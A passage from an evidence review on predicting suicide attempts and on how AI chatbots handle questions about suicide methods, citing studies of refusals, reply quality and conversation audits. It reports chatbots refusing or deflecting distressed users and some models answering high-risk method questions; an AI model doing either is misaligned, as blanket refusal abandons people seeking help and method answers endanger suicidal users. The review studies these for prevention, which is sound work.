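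When the researchers considered the theory's factors together, only perceived burdensomeness predicted attempts. The odds of an attempt were 2.34 times as high for each standard deviation increase in burdensomeness. For example, if a patient with an average score had a 20% chance of an attempt, a patient one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 37%.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC for burdensomeness was 0.729, so a randomly chosen patient who made an attempt would score higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73% of the time. Forkmann and colleagues note that this is no better than traditional risk factors such as depression and hopelessness. The result also does not fit the theory well, because burdensomeness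 should make people want to die without leading directly to an attempt.

#### Patients' own sense of being capable

One item on the capability questionnaire did differ between the groups, as patients who later attempted suicide had been more likely to rate themselves as capable of it. Answers to the five questions on fear and the five on pain did not differ.

Patients may have known something about themselves that the other questions missed. They may also, as with the similar question on the Beck scale, have been thinking of their access to means, a previous attempt or how strongly they intended to try again. The result comes from a simple comparison between the groups, one of many in the study, that did not adjust for suicidal ideation or past attempts. It gives clinicians a reason to ask the question and take a "yes" seriously, but not to be reassured by a "no".

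### Replies from the theory's defenders

The theory's supporters have three replies to this study, all of which Forkmann and colleagues acknowledge. The most important is that Joiner's theory is about lethal and near-lethal attempts, while the study counted attempts of any severity. Fearlessness and pain tolerance might have little effect on whether someone attempts suicide but a large effect on how dangerous the attempt is. The analysis also could not include two patients who died by suicide before the first follow-up, because it covered only people who reported on the whole year.

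This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because deaths and near-deaths are so rare that researchers would need very large samples to predict them. It would also make measuring capability less useful in practice, because a company cannot treat less dangerous attempts as unimportant. A person may survive such an attempt with lasting injuries, and one attempt raises the risk of another.

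Another reply is that 12 months is too long, because the theory's factors are supposed to be immediate causes of an attempt and a patient's scores may have changed by the time it happened. But in the theory, acquired capability is more stable than burdensomeness, so it should have been the better predictor a year ahead, and instead burdensomeness was. The reply is stronger if capability changes from day to day, as some of the diary studies suggest, but then a single measurement would soon be out of date.

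The final reply is that the study was too small to detect the effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed 195 patients and expected to lose 25% to 30% of those who enrolled, but they lost 43% and ended with 175. A three-way interaction is hard to detect with only 43 attempts, especially if it is as small as the one Chu and colleagues found. Patients who dropped out had initial scores similar to those of patients who stayed, but they may have made more attempts afterwards.

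The choice of patients may also have made capability look less predictive than it is. More than half had just attempted suicide, so many were probably already high in capability. A factor that nearly everyone in a group shares cannot explain much of the differences among its members, just as height poorly predicts who scores most among professional basketball players. Capability might predict attempts better in the general population.

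For these reasons, the study does not refute the theory. It is still more informative than a survey of past attempts. Its main result also matches those of two earlier studies that followed adolescent psychiatric patients, although both measured capability only indirectly.

#### A wider objection

Other critics doubt that better measurement would help. In *The emperor's new clothes?*, Hjelmeland and Loa Knizek (2019) argue that suicide has many causes and depends heavily on a person's circumstances. They are surprised that so many researchers have embraced a theory with only three factors, all internal and psychological.

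The theory leaves some room for circumstances. Its supporters say, for example, that unemployment, homelessness and illness can make people feel like a burden. The objection is therefore strongest where circumstances affect suicide without changing one of the three factors. Access to means is a clear example, since it can change what a person is able to do without changing how they feel. Culture may be another, if the same feeling of being a burden has different consequences in different places.

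Forkmann and colleagues partly agree. They think there are probably many paths to suicidal behaviour and that accurate prediction would require a complex combination of many factors. Some researchers are using machine learning to look for such combinations, but Forkmann and colleagues call the results inconclusive and expect prediction to remain approximate. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 365 studies that followed people over time, Franklin and others found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only weakly and that prediction had not improved in 50 years.

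### What a capability flag would be worth

Even a measure much better than the present ones would make many mistakes, because most people with suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide. Suppose that a company built a flag to identify which of its suicidal users were capable of acting. Two numbers describe how well it would work. Sensitivity is the share of people who will make an attempt that it marks, and specificity is the share of people who will not that it correctly leaves unmarked. If *q* is the proportion of people who will make an attempt, then

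share of flagged people who attempt = (sensitivity × *q*) / [sensitivity × *q* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *q*)]

The American estimates that Van Orden and colleagues cite imply that about 182 of every 1,000 people with serious suicidal thoughts attempt suicide in a given year (0.6% divided by 3.3%). Suppose the flag has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It would mark 127 of the 182 people who will attempt suicide and miss 55. It would also mark 245 of the 818 who will not. Of the 372 people marked, only 34% would attempt suicide within the year.

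The company could change the threshold, but only by exchanging one kind of mistake for another. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, the same measure could give any of these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | Flagged people who attempt | Attempters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 41% | 90% | 157 | 48% | 107 |
| Middle | 70% | 70% | 372 | 34% | 55 |
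| Low | 90% | 41% | 647 | 25% | 18 |

The high threshold misses more than half of the people who will attempt suicide. The low threshold flags nearly two thirds of people with suicidal thoughts, which is not much different from treating them all as at risk.

These figures are probably too favourable to a capability flag. On the same bell-curve assumption, a sensitivity and specificity of 70% correspond to an AUC of about 0.77. In the German study, capability did worse than burdensomeness, the best of the theory's predictors, whose AUC of 0.729 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 67%. More recent American data also suggest a lower rate of attempts. In 2024, about 15% of adults who seriously considered suicide attempted it, and at that rate only 30% of the people flagged at the middle threshold would make an attempt.

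The calculation also assumes that everyone who attempts suicide reported serious suicidal thoughts in the same year, and that chatbot users with such thoughts attempt suicide as often as other Americans who have them. It ignores any help people receive after being flagged. It assumes that the flag works equally well for everyone, although users who fear the consequences might hide how they feel. A chatbot would have to judge capability from conversation, and questionnaire results from hospital patients do not show how accurately it could do so.

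The 34% risk also covers a whole year, but a chatbot has to decide what to say now. If the attempts were spread evenly, only about 0.7% of the people flagged would make one in any given week. The risk could be much higher for someone who turns to a chatbot during a crisis, but a general measure of capability would not show when that crisis was happening.

Suicide deaths are much harder to predict than attempts. By the same American estimates, at most about three in 1,000 people with serious suicidal thoughts die by suicide within a year. A flag that correctly classified 70% of those who die and 70% of those who don't would catch about two of the three but wrongly mark about 299 others, so under 1% of the people it marked would die by suicide. *Can clinician's risk assessments distinguish those who disclose suicidal ideation* cites a 1983 paper by Pokorny that reached a similar conclusion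 about psychiatric patients, among whom suicide was too rare to predict individually with the measures available.

Existing risk scales do somewhat better than this example, but still poorly. Christiansen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 5.5% of people rated as high risk died by suicide, and 26.3% harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The figure for deaths may be higher than in the example because of the people studied, since any scale will be right more often in a group where more people die.

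How much these errors matter depends on what the company does with the flag. The 245 people flagged unnecessarily lose little if the chatbot asks another question or checks whether someone is nearby, but they lose more if the company contacts their parents or the police. It would be most dangerous to treat the absence of a flag as permission to answer questions about methods. At the middle threshold, 628 of the 1,000 people would have no flag, and 55 of them, or about one in 11, would attempt suicide within the year.

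## Whether information about a method raises the risk

A company that cannot tell which users would act on suicidal thoughts has to base its rule on how much harm method information does. The information could turn a thought into an attempt, make an attempt happen sooner, or make it more dangerous without affecting whether it happens. Research on acquired capability offers little evidence about any of these effects. More useful evidence comes from surveys of practical capability, studies of people who searched online, and research on news reports and access to means.

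### Practical capability and attempts

Bayliss and colleagues reviewed 90 studies, only eight of which were mainly about practical capability. They classed one as being about knowledge alone, and it measured whether 4,882 young people had been exposed to suicide, not what they knew about methods.

Three further studies gave university students Klonsky and May's questionnaire on the three types of capability. Dhingra and others surveyed 665 students, about 161 of whom had attempted suicide. Practical and acquired capability each predicted a past attempt after adjusting for suicidal desire, but dispositional capability did not. Yang and others surveyed 1,097 students in China. The three types combined distinguished students who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it, but acquired and dispositional capability did not do so on their own. Only about 42 of these students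 had made an attempt, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The third study, of 909 students in Iran, is hard to interpret because it reports both that acquired capability had a significant effect on attempts and that none of the three types did. Bayliss and colleagues could not reconcile the two statements. The separate Iranian study in Etherson and colleagues' review was clearer and favoured practical capability.

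On balance, these surveys suggest that practical capability matters, but they are poor evidence on whether information about a method raises the risk. A practical score combines knowledge with access, so a person who keeps the means at home can score highly without having looked anything up. The students also reported past attempts, so some of their knowledge may have come from those attempts.

Surveys that count attempts could also miss an increase in deaths, because method information could make attempts more lethal without making them more frequent. Bayliss and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 64,770 people in which the method was a critical difference between fatal and non-fatal attempts, although nobody knew how people had chosen it.

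#### Exposure to other people's self-harm

O'Connor and Kirtley cite research by Mars and others on a birth cohort of 4,772 adolescents. Exposure to other people's self-harm, along with psychiatric disorder, most clearly distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. Information, imitation, reduced fear or a shared family problem could each explain this. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues, 2024) counts the study as a test of all three main theories, which shows that the study can do little to separate them.

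In a study of 185 adolescents, self-harm in the family, but not among friends, distinguished those who had acted from those who had only thought about it. If this difference came from learning about methods, friends should be as good a source as relatives. Shared genes or troubles at home would explain it more easily, although the sample was small.

### People who search online for methods

British researchers have measured how common suicide-related internet use is in several groups. *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm* (Mars, Heron and colleagues, 2015) surveyed members of a birth cohort at age 21. *Suicide and Self-Harm Related Internet Use* (Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues, 2018) used hospital assessments of people who had harmed themselves. *Online harms?* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2023) relied mainly on inquests into the deaths of young people.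 *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaires completed by the patients' clinicians. *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues) surveyed patients who had recently been suicidal.

| People studied | Any suicide-related internet use | Looked for or read method information |
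|---|---|---|
| 3,946 people aged 21 | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,192 adults in hospital after self-harm | 8.4% | At least 4.8% |
| 544 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide | 24% | 13% |
| 9,875 mental health patients who died by suicide | 8% | 5% |
| 696 suicidal mental health patients | 75% | 45% |

The figures vary so much partly because the researchers asked different questions. The hospital staff asked only about internet use connected with that episode. The figures for deaths are probably too low, because a clinician or coroner may never learn what someone read. For 43% of the patients who died, clinicians did not know whether they had used the internet in this way, and the researchers left those patients out. The last figure may be too high, because the participants were volunteers recruited largely online.

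Searching for methods is a sign of danger. In the hospital study, adults with high suicidal intent had almost five times the odds of suicide-related internet use as those with low intent. In the same survey of 696 patients, 32.5% of those who had used the internet in this way had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 9.2% of the rest (Bojanić, 2025, *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*). But people who already intend to die have more reason to search, so these differences would appear even if the information had no effect.

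Padmanathan and colleagues also found that about 14% of the adults harmed themselves again and returned to hospital within six months, and that those who had used the internet were no more likely to do so. The odds ratio was 1.06, but its confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 2.06, so the true effect could be anything from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. A count of return visits also does not measure how dangerous the later episodes were.

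#### Whether searching changes what people do

Searching appears to be related to the choice of method. Bojanić and colleagues compared the 759 patients who had used the internet in connection with suicide to 3,795 patients of the same sex and similar age who were not known to have done so. The methods used differed somewhat between the two groups. However, because everyone in both groups had died by suicide, the comparison cannot show whether online information made death more likely. The internet users were also about twice as likely to have died on or near a significant date, such as a birthday. This suggests that they had planned more, and searching may have been just part of that planning.

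Interviews give the most direct account of how information affects an attempt. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 20 hospital patients who had harmed themselves and 13 young people from the general population. Three quarters of the patients had deliberately researched methods while planning an attempt or intending to plan one. Half of the patients interviewed had planned and carried out an attempt based on what they found, according to *Priorities for suicide prevention*, the University of Bristol's summary of the wider project.

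That is good evidence that information can shape an attempt, but not that it shapes half of all attempts, because the researchers invited only patients who had used the internet in connection with their self-harm. About 8% of the hospital patients in the wider project had done so. If half of them acted on their research, it influenced about 4% of the episodes. This is a rough estimate from 20 interviews in the mid-2010s, and the share could be much higher now. The interviews also cannot show what the patients would have done without the information. Some might have made a less dangerous attempt, or none.

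The information also put some patients off a particular method. But most of these patients were comparing methods, so rejecting one could bring them closer to choosing another. Their reaction therefore doesn't show that frank answers protect people.

The young people behaved differently. Around half had seen material about methods, but nearly all of those had looked at it only superficially, often after coming across it while trying to understand their feelings. Many moved back and forth between this material and offers of help. Similarly, in the survey of 21-year-olds, 100 of the 123 who had read sites about how to hurt or kill oneself had also visited sites offering help. A person who asks about methods may therefore still want help, although the hospital patients mostly avoided it when their suicidal thoughts were most intense.

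### News reports that describe a method

Research on the media, unlike the surveys, shows a clear order of events. A newspaper reports a death on a known date, and researchers can compare the number of suicides before and after it. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 20 such studies, which covered real deaths and tracked suicides for up to two months. Suicides rose by 13% after reports that a celebrity had died by suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%, according to a summary by SPS, a medicines advice service in Britain's National Health Service.

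Some of the 30% rise could be people who would otherwise have died by suicide using a different method. If switching explained the whole rise, the total number of suicides would have stayed the same. The total rose by 13%, which suggests that switching is not the whole explanation.

The increase may not be due to information either. A report of a celebrity's death can make suicide seem like an understandable response to trouble, especially to readers who identify with the person. It may also remind readers of a method they already knew about. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers would need to compare similar deaths that newspapers reported with and without the method. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most support a causal effect of media reporting. That conclusion is about reporting as a whole, and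 the review found that the amount and quality of coverage both matter.

If method details do harm, persuading journalists to leave them out should save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After the release of guidelines, news items were 33% more likely to avoid describing the method. Only three of the studies measured suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about deaths.

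The most striking result comes from Vienna, where a suicide prevention association issued guidelines in mid-1987 and asked newspapers to stop or minimize their coverage of suicide. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that suicides and attempts of the kind the newspapers had been covering fell from 19 in the first half of that year to three in the second, and the number stayed low. Other changes at the time could have contributed. Because the newspapers were asked to cut back all their coverage of suicide, the fall does not show that the details in particular were harmful.

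### Means restriction and method substitution

Means restriction targets the physical side of practical capability. Anestis, Law and colleagues (2017) argue in *Treating the Capability for Suicide* that prevention has focused too much on reducing the desire to die. They favour measures that make a whole population less able to act, partly because these also protect people who never tell anyone they are suicidal.

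Bayliss and colleagues describe two studies that support this approach. In one, suicides on nearby city bridges appeared to fall after authorities put barriers on a bridge. In the other, US state laws requiring background checks or waiting periods for gun buyers appeared to reduce suicide deaths. Both studies compared places or periods rather than following individuals, so other prevention work could explain some of the difference.

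Method substitution, the obvious objection to means restriction, would cancel the benefit completely only if almost everyone switched to another method and that method were just as dangerous. Suppose a barrier stops 100 people who would otherwise have died. If 40 of them attempt suicide in another way and half of those survive, 20 people die instead of 100.

The interpersonal theory includes a stronger claim, that people who cannot use their chosen method typically do not switch. The bridge study is consistent with this, because the deaths did not simply move to other bridges, though some people may have used a different method elsewhere. But most of the hospital patients Biddle and colleagues interviewed had looked for new methods, often after surviving an attempt, and some had turned to another after ruling one out. This makes the claim doubtful for people who have made several attempts.

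Both findings can be right because they concern different situations. A person who meets a barrier during a crisis has to think of an alternative, get access to it and overcome their fear of it while the crisis lasts. The patients had weeks or months between attempts and could use the internet. If this explanation is correct, lack of knowledge helps prevent people from switching methods, and a chatbot that suggested an alternative could undo some of the protection that a barrier or a locked cupboard provides. No study described here has tested this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to be particularly strict about questions from someone whose first plan has just failed.

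### The argument that the information is a search away

Opponents of strict withholding point out that a user whom a chatbot refuses can turn to a search engine, and they are right that the information is available. The University of Bristol found that harmful material was abundant and easy to reach, and the determined patients in the interviews usually found what they wanted. The link between searching and suicide across a whole population also looks fairly weak. *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, which used search terms supplied by patients, reports only modest associations.

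Availability reduces the harm of answering, but it reduces the benefit too. Under the earlier formula, answering is worthwhile when the suicidal share of the people asking, *p*, is below *b* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the average benefit to the others and *c* the average harm to those who are suicidal. Now suppose that a fraction *a* of both groups would immediately find the same answer elsewhere. The chatbot's answer makes no difference to them, so the average benefit falls to (1 − *a*)*b* and the average harm to (1 − *a*)*c*. The condition becomes

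*p* < (1 − *a*)*b* / [(1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *a*)*c*] = *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If 90% of people could find the answer elsewhere, a refusal would protect only a tenth as many suicidal users as it would if nobody could, but it would also inconvenience a tenth as many novelists and clinicians, so the threshold for refusing stays the same. Easy availability favours answering only if suicidal people are better than everyone else at finding the information. In practice it may favour refusing, because doctors can consult professional reference works and colleagues.

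The calculation assumes that an answer found elsewhere is equivalent to one from a chatbot, but the interviews suggest that it often isn't. The patients spent time checking facts against several sources, and many distrusted what other users had written. Some avoided personal accounts because these made suicide feel too real and weakened their resolve. Searching also exposes people to offers of help, although fewer than half of the patients in the survey by Bojanić and colleagues engaged with suicide prevention messages. A chatbot could give a person the facts without any of these interruptions.

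Refusal probably also affects some people more than others. It may only delay a person determined to find an answer, though a delay can matter if the crisis passes in the meantime. It could do more for people like the young interviewees, who were ambivalent and mostly did not research methods in depth. A clear answer from a chatbot might give them detail they would not have looked for.

### What a chatbot could add

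Method information from a chatbot could be more dangerous than the same facts on a web page because a chatbot can tailor its answers and respond to follow-up questions. It can take account of what the user has at home and who might interrupt them, and the user can ask about an obstacle that would have stopped someone reading a web page. It can also reassure a hesitant person that their understanding is correct or that something will not hurt.

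None of the studies of online searching measured these additions. Biddle and colleagues finished their interviews in 2016, and the British data on patients' deaths end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey of 696 patients did not list talking to a chatbot among its online activities. The interviews are not much of a substitute either, because only one of the 20 hospital patients had sought extensive advice about methods from other people online.

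Without putting anyone at risk, specialists in suicide prevention could compare a chatbot's replies with what an ordinary search turns up in the same amount of time, and judge how much more specific, certain or usable the replies are. That would show how much information a chatbot adds, but not how many people would act on it. To study that, coroners and hospital staff could ask about chatbots separately from other internet use. The results would still be hard to interpret, because people who ask about methods are already at higher risk.

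Until such results exist, a company has to reason from evidence about other things:

| | What changes | Who is affected | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Whether the means are within reach | Everyone in a place, whether or not they are known to be at risk | Fewer deaths after barriers and gun laws |
| Public reporting | Whether a method comes to mind and seems acceptable | A large audience, most of whom were not looking for it | More deaths after reports about celebrities |
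| Private answers | What one person knows and how certain they are | A user who chose to ask | Surveys and interviews about online searching |

The evidence on physical access applies least well to information about methods. A barrier stops everyone who reaches it, whereas a person can look elsewhere if a chatbot refuses. Studies of barriers therefore probably overstate how much withholding information protects people. They apply much more directly when a chatbot helps someone move the means out of reach, because that is means restriction.

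Research on news reports of suicide is a closer comparison because it concerns words rather than objects, but its percentages do not transfer to chatbots. A report of a celebrity's suicide reaches millions of people who did not ask for it and combines the method with a story about someone they may admire, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches one user and need not contain a story. But someone who asks about a method is much more likely to be suicidal than the average newspaper reader, so each answer could carry a greater risk even though far fewer people see it.

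The interviews with patients are the closest match. They show that some people find method information, rely on it and act on it, which supports withholding it from people who may be suicidal. The interviews do not measure *c*, the average harm of an answer, so a company that wants to make exceptions has to allow that *c* could be large.

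## What happens when a chatbot refuses, and when it engages

Withholding method information protects some users, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all could harm people who came to it for help. A suicidal user might take the refusal as more evidence that nobody wants to hear from them, which would increase thwarted belongingness. They might also conclude that their troubles are too much even for a machine, which would increase perceived burdensomeness. The second effect would be especially worrying because burdensomeness was the only factor in the theory that predicted new attempts in Forkmann and colleagues' study of German patients.

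Ni and Yang's *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the harm caused by a chatbot's sudden refusal "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that confiding in a chatbot makes people feel safe with it, so a sudden refusal breaks the connection when they most need steady care. They propose that chatbots use techniques from human crisis workers to end such conversations gently. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often the harm occurs.

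The interpersonal theory can also support the opposite conclusion. Belongingness depends on close and caring ties, and many users may not feel that kind of tie to a chatbot. A refusal might lead some of them to talk to a friend who could provide one. A chatbot also gives people who feel like a burden somewhere to talk, but they may remain just as convinced that they would burden a human listener.

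### What users and clinicians say about refusals

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals, and some of their answers fit Ni and Yang's argument. One user felt shame when a chatbot refused to discuss a subject, and another said, "I felt like I was losing a friend". A professional thought that someone who was already hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

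Tang and colleagues also count replies that steer the user to another topic as refusals. Users found these distancing too, and one preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. A chatbot that withholds method information but keeps talking may therefore still leave users feeling rejected, especially if it uses stock phrases. Users wanted the chatbot to explain a refusal by its own limits rather than their behaviour, and to let them go on talking.

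Hurt feelings did not always last. One man who had been angry later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user switched to a different chatbot. In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects (slightly harmful) and 4.07 for long-term effects (about neutral).

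The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, even if it felt like abandonment, because they could not predict how someone in distress would react to a chatbot's reply. One said that giving only a crisis number could feel like the chatbot hanging up. Another said her clients often get upset when she has to act on their suicidal intent, and some say they will stop confiding in her. She can try to repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted a chatbot could.

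This is good evidence that refusals can hurt, but not that they make people more suicidal. The descriptions in the survey came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, and several of the refusals users recalled were unrelated to suicide. Nobody measured belongingness or burdensomeness before and after a refusal.

### Turning to a chatbot in a crisis

Refusal would do less harm if users then called a helpline. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 American adults to describe a time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person found the repeated referrals frustrating. More than half had never tried a helpline. The paper also cites research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who use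 them, but that few people call after seeing a number in search results.

Many took other useful steps after the conversation: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. So talking to a chatbot did not stop these people from turning to others. But the survey cannot show that it helped them do so, and some might have called a friend sooner without it.

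People's reasons for choosing a chatbot are also relevant to the theory. About a third had no professional or friend available, a third feared being judged, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. If a chatbot refuses to engage, someone in the last group could lose the only listener they were willing to use. Ajmani and colleagues recommend using the conversation to prepare people to talk to someone, for example by helping them choose whom to approach and practise what to say.

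The sample probably makes chatbots look better than they are. Everyone in it had used one in a crisis, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, and anyone who had died could not take part. Only four people said they had been actively suicidal at the time, so the survey provides little evidence about the users at greatest risk.

### How models reply to suicidal posts

Goel and colleagues compared refusal with the quality of the replies models gave when they engaged. They tested eight models on three sets of social media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X that human annotators had labelled as being about self-harm.

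In the experiment, each model answered each post under four conditions: no extra help, labels describing the post, a response protocol written with clinicians, and both the labels and the protocol. For the Reddit posts, software based on the interpersonal theory chose from eight labels, including loneliness, burdensomeness and acquired capability. The instructions defined acquired capability much as Joiner does. Posts in the other two sets had a single label for self-harm.

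The protocol had three levels of concern. When the researchers chose the level from the theory's labels, thwarted belongingness, burdensomeness and acquired capability together called for a crisis response. Acquired capability with one of the others called for an intermediate response, and acquired capability alone called for ordinary support. When a model had the protocol but no labels, it chose the level itself, and any expression of suicidal thoughts was enough for a crisis response.

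A separate AI model graded the replies without knowing which instructions had produced them. It counted as refusals not only explicit ones but also bare referrals and generic sympathy that ignored what the person had written. It also checked each reply for 29 faults, such as missing signs of suicide risk, giving inaccurate information or agreeing with harmful beliefs. Goel and colleagues call the share of replies with at least one fault "response risk". The results for the Reddit posts were:

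| Model | Refusals: no help | Refusals: labels | Refusals: protocol | Risk: no help | Risk: labels | Risk: protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
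| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

A model that rarely refuses can still be unsafe. Without help, MedGemma had a refusal rate of only 0.7%, but nearly two thirds of its replies had a fault. Among the models that refused most, the labels nearly eliminated Llama's refusals and cut Phi's explicit refusals from 9.2% to 1.9%, although Phi's overall refusal rate did not change significantly. But the labels also raised response risk significantly in four of the eight models and lowered it in none.

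Most of the increase came from replies that missed or mishandled signs of danger or distress, even though the labels pointed these out. This may be partly because the instructions told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have led some models to avoid the subject of suicide. On the posts from X, labels raised the share of Gemma's replies with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included unreliable sources of support and needless escalation.

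The protocol, which told the model what to do, helped far more than giving it the theory's labels for the person. On its own, the protocol significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and set of posts, and both exceptions were on the small set from X. With labels added, risk fell in all 24.

In a crisis, the protocol calls for the model to express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, direct them to emergency services, 988 and someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe and can contact one of these. The response should be about 150 words, without coping exercises or general advice. The results support a brief, personal handover to human help, but they don't show that a long supportive conversation is safe.

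The size of the improvement also calls for caution, because some improvement was almost guaranteed. The protocol tells models to acknowledge danger and refer people to professionals, and the grader marks down replies that don't. None of the 29 faults specifically concerns method information, so a low risk score is weak evidence that a reply withheld it.

The experiment is even less informative about acquired capability. The Reddit posts had several labels that together put them at the crisis level, so nobody can tell what the capability label contributed. Goel and colleagues also tested single posts rather than conversations, relied on AI judges, and did not measure what happened to anyone who read such a reply.

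### Questions graded by clinicians

A 2025 study by McBain and others, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, tested how chatbots respond to requests for information rather than disclosures. It used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk: six very high, five high, ten medium, five low and four very low. A chatbot that matched the clinicians' judgement would answer the lowest-risk questions freely and become more guarded as the risk rose.

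Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same questions to newer models, 100 times each, and measured how often each model gave the information requested. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that they included in the comparison. A fifth had research funding from the company. These are the results for four of the seven models:

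| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| High | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 68.7% | 66.1% | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| Low | 93.0% | 92.4% | 64.6% | 26.6% |
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.2 refused very-high-risk questions but answered more than half of the high-risk ones, most of which sought information about methods. Ash avoided the high-risk questions but also rarely answered the safest ones, which were about statistics and policy. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding questions indiscriminately, and that directness alone does not measure safety. GPT-5.2 would be more useful to a researcher, but Ash's caution about methods would be safer for a suicidal user.

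The researchers tested the underlying models without the safeguards that companies add to their products, so users of those products might have received different answers. Only a few of the questions included any information about the person asking, and none of those were requests for facts about a method. The test therefore cannot show whether a model that gives such facts would still give them after a user said they wanted to die.

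### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also checked how Ash handled real users. They randomly selected 20,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge screened each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, to see whether the chatbot had provided crisis resources anyway.

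| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The September total is higher partly because one positive reading out of four was enough for a flag, while the December rule required three. All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

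Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But 264 of those 800 did not involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the classifier was right about all 456 conversations it caught, the failure rate among relevant conversations was three in 536, or 0.56%. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate was 3.75%.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases that the AI judge had missed. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 3/*n*, which here is 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean that Ash fails in half of the conversations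 that involve them.

The audit shows that Ash usually gave crisis resources when it should have, but how often it failed is very uncertain. The audit does not show whether users contacted anyone. A chatbot could also pass even if it gave a helpline number and then said something harmful, because the audit did not measure the rest of the conversation.

### What tests of single messages miss

A fault that is too rare to appear in a short test can become likely over a long conversation. If each reply has an independent probability *e* of revealing method information, the probability of at least one such reply in *n* is

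1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A test of 100 single messages would find no dangerous replies about 90% of the time. But a user who received 300 replies would have a 26% chance of getting at least one, and after 1,000 replies the chance would be 63%. Real replies are not independent, since each depends on what came before, but the example shows that long use can be risky even if the safeguards never weaken.

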